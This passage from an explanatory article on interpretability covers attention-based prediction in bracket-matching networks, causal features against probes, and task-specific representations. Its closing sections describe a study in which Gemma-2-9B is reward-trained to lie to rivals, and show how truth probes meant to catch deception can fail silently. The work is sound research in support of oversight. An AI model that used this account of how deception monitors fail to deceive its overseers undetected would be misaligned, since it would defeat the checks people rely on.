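| `(()(` | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | No |

The networks differed in their number of layers and attention heads, in weight decay (how strongly training penalised large weights), and in their random starting weights and order of examples. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar kinds of string correctly. But their answers varied widely on 1,000 new strings where the rules disagree. For example, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 18 only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one.

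Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the networks' attention on familiar strings. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they looked at how much weight each head gave from that marker to earlier positions. Some heads reliably separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others, which is the information the nesting rule needs. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule.

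The researchers also fitted predictors on 150 networks, tested them on the other 120, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictors based on the attention heads scored 0.85, and those based on the training settings alone scored 0.95. When the researchers held out all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay, the settings-based predictors scored only 0.54 and the head-based ones 0.73. The internal pattern was therefore most useful for networks trained with an unfamiliar combination of settings. For these scores, a network counted as nesting if it lay in a particular region of a t-SNE plot of the networks' answers, so the exact values depend partly on that plot.

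A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model that has learned the grammatical rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" One that just moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Some models had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, and 76% of these mostly followed the grammatical rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so the difference is modest.

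### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

To test whether the bracket networks used these heads, Li and colleagues ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on which positions the heads favoured on the new strings. Some heads always gave most weight to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation. Other heads favoured the remaining positions on the new strings. Their presence also predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but networks with these heads followed it more often after the ablation, so the heads had been interfering with the rule.

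This finding depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had when making predictions, ablation tended to make networks with either kind follow the nesting rule less often. A quarter of the heads of the second kind behave differently on new strings, which helps explain the difference. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed the models' use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point, although those heads were weaker predictors.

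The effect of ablation also depended on the data. It lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the new ones. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar data would have concluded that these attention patterns contributed little to accuracy.

### The argument from other sciences

Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. Geneticists, for instance, have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Interventions can also mislead, as when editing genes with CRISPR activates p53, which suppresses tumours. Experimenters may then unintentionally select cells in which p53 is defective, distorting cancer research. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view, in which the aim of a scientific model is to predict observations and its concepts need not correspond to real parts of the system.

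Red hair can help predict how someone will respond to a painkiller without affecting that response, for instance if the same genes influence both. But the prediction would fail in a group where many people had dyed their hair red, because dye does not change genes. Joshi and colleagues object on similar grounds to relying on methods just because they work. They acknowledge that probes can predict well, but note that probes often fail on new kinds of input. They argue that in safety-critical uses, people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working, which they cannot learn from an association alone.

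The comparison with genetics also depends on having a large population with known outcomes. Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks and could check which rule each one followed, but they acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. Someone studying a single commercial model can still collect thousands of inputs with known outcomes, which would support predictions about similar inputs but not necessarily about unfamiliar ones.

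### Whether causal features predict better

If Joshi and colleagues are right, the features a model uses should predict its behaviour on new inputs better than features that only correlate with the output. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether a language model's answers were correct. They found directions that control the answer. For each new input, they copied the model's internal values along those directions into runs on inputs it had answered correctly, and measured how reliably the output changed to match.

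One task was to judge whether a price lay between two bounds. When the researchers changed the currency format, for instance from dollars to lira, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.627. Their method's AUROC started lower, at 0.907, but fell only to 0.856. The method did best in eight of ten such tests across five tasks.

Results on computer code were less consistent. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether their own programs were correct. To predict which judgements were right, they trained predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe restricted to directions that control the verdict averaged 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the full activations. For gpt-oss-20b, causal methods had no significant advantage. When the researchers moved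 from competition problems to practical programming tasks, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5.

In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, changing the identified directions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But a probe on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language, no better than a probe on random directions. So a direction can control a verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right. The bracket networks suggest that good predictions are also possible without causal use.

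The predictors in the code study were better at identifying problems where the model judges badly than at identifying individual bad judgements. Among programs written for the same problem, the predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored only about 0.62 in a new language. The predictors could help someone decide which problems need proper testing, but they are a poor way to choose between several solutions to one problem.

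*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task for olympiad mathematics. Competitors receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. In the organisers' first tests, a probe was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied widely between test runs.

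### When a representation has to reflect the task

A map is also a better guide to behaviour if the network's task constrains its representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when it does for two-layer linear networks, which compute

h = W₁x  
output = W₂h

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from h to Qh. The two changes cancel in the output, so the network still computes the same function. Changing W₂ alone changes the function without affecting the representation.

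Braun and colleagues showed that a network can perform the same task with very different internal representations. Their network assigned items to places in a hierarchy, and it still performed perfectly when they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. Neither performance on new data nor robustness to input noise ruled out such arbitrary representations.

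Robustness to noise in the weights did. Suppose the output should equal x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| h₂ | 0 | 10x₂ |
| Output | h₁ | h₁ |
| Output if x₁ is off by e | x₁ + e | x₁ + e |
| Output if the weight from h₂ to the output is off by e | x₁ | x₁ + 10ex₂ |

If x₁ and x₂ vary equally, network B's hidden layer varies most along a direction the network doesn't use, as in the earlier PCA example. An error in the input affects both networks equally, but an error in the output weight affects only B, because B has a large activation that the task does not need. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected loss grows with

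‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs. The first term measures the size of the hidden activations and the second the size of the output weights. In the networks that minimise this sum, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs' hidden vectors are. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. In these networks, every direction in which the hidden vectors vary affects the output, so the gap between what a layer contains and what the network uses disappears.

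A reader who knows that a linear network is of this kind can infer from distances in the hidden layer which inputs the task treats alike. The directions of the axes are still arbitrary, because rotating all the hidden vectors doesn't change their similarities. The reader also needs to know what training minimised. If it minimised the total size of the weights instead, the similarities are still fixed, but they generally reflect resemblances between the inputs as well as the task, so a cluster might contain inputs that merely look alike.

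These theorems do not cover large language models, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They made its representations of 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. They had to optimise deliberately for this picture, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights produced task-specific representations. The experiments therefore show that arbitrary maps are possible in nonlinear networks, but not that they are common.

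The same freedom affects comparisons between networks, because two networks can give similar outputs without having similar representations. If their outputs differ, though, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

### Two variables that agree in every training case

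Even an association that is perfect in the training data can reverse elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in truth probes, which some researchers propose using to detect deception. In the paper's game, a language model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game requires | In the probe's training data |
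|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model answers honestly. The secret bit and the required answer are always the same in these conversations, so the researcher cannot tell from the training data which one the probe has learned to detect. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the secret bit is a, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − a.

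Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both kinds of listener scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still decodable, although the first probe's score could easily suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mix of listeners may not account for the whole improvement.

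Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on conversations with allies under different system prompts. When tested under one of those prompts, both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A probe trained this way also does not always follow the required answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, yet such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at predicting the truth.

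Steering Gemma along the direction of the probe that detected the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The probe can still be used as a detector, since a detector only has to be accurate.

### Testing the association where it will be used

An association is safe to use only if it holds in the setting where someone plans to apply it. Testing this requires cases from that setting with known outcomes, including some in which the competing variables differ. For the truth probe, that means including conversations in which the model lies. If the probe makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases of this kind, its error rate on such cases is probably below 1%. Testing it on more conversations with allies doesn't show how accurate it will be with rivals.

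The test has to be repeated when the setting changes. Jayabahu's main game states the secret bit in the prompt, so the improved probe may have detected only a copy of it. When the same model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the improved probe, without retraining, scored as low as 0.282. A new probe trained on that version of the game reached 1.000, so the information was still present even though the old association no longer held.

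As Jayabahu acknowledges, people monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no labelled lies to test a probe on. They can still use the probe's flags to decide which conversations to check first, but the absence of a flag is not evidence that the model is honest.
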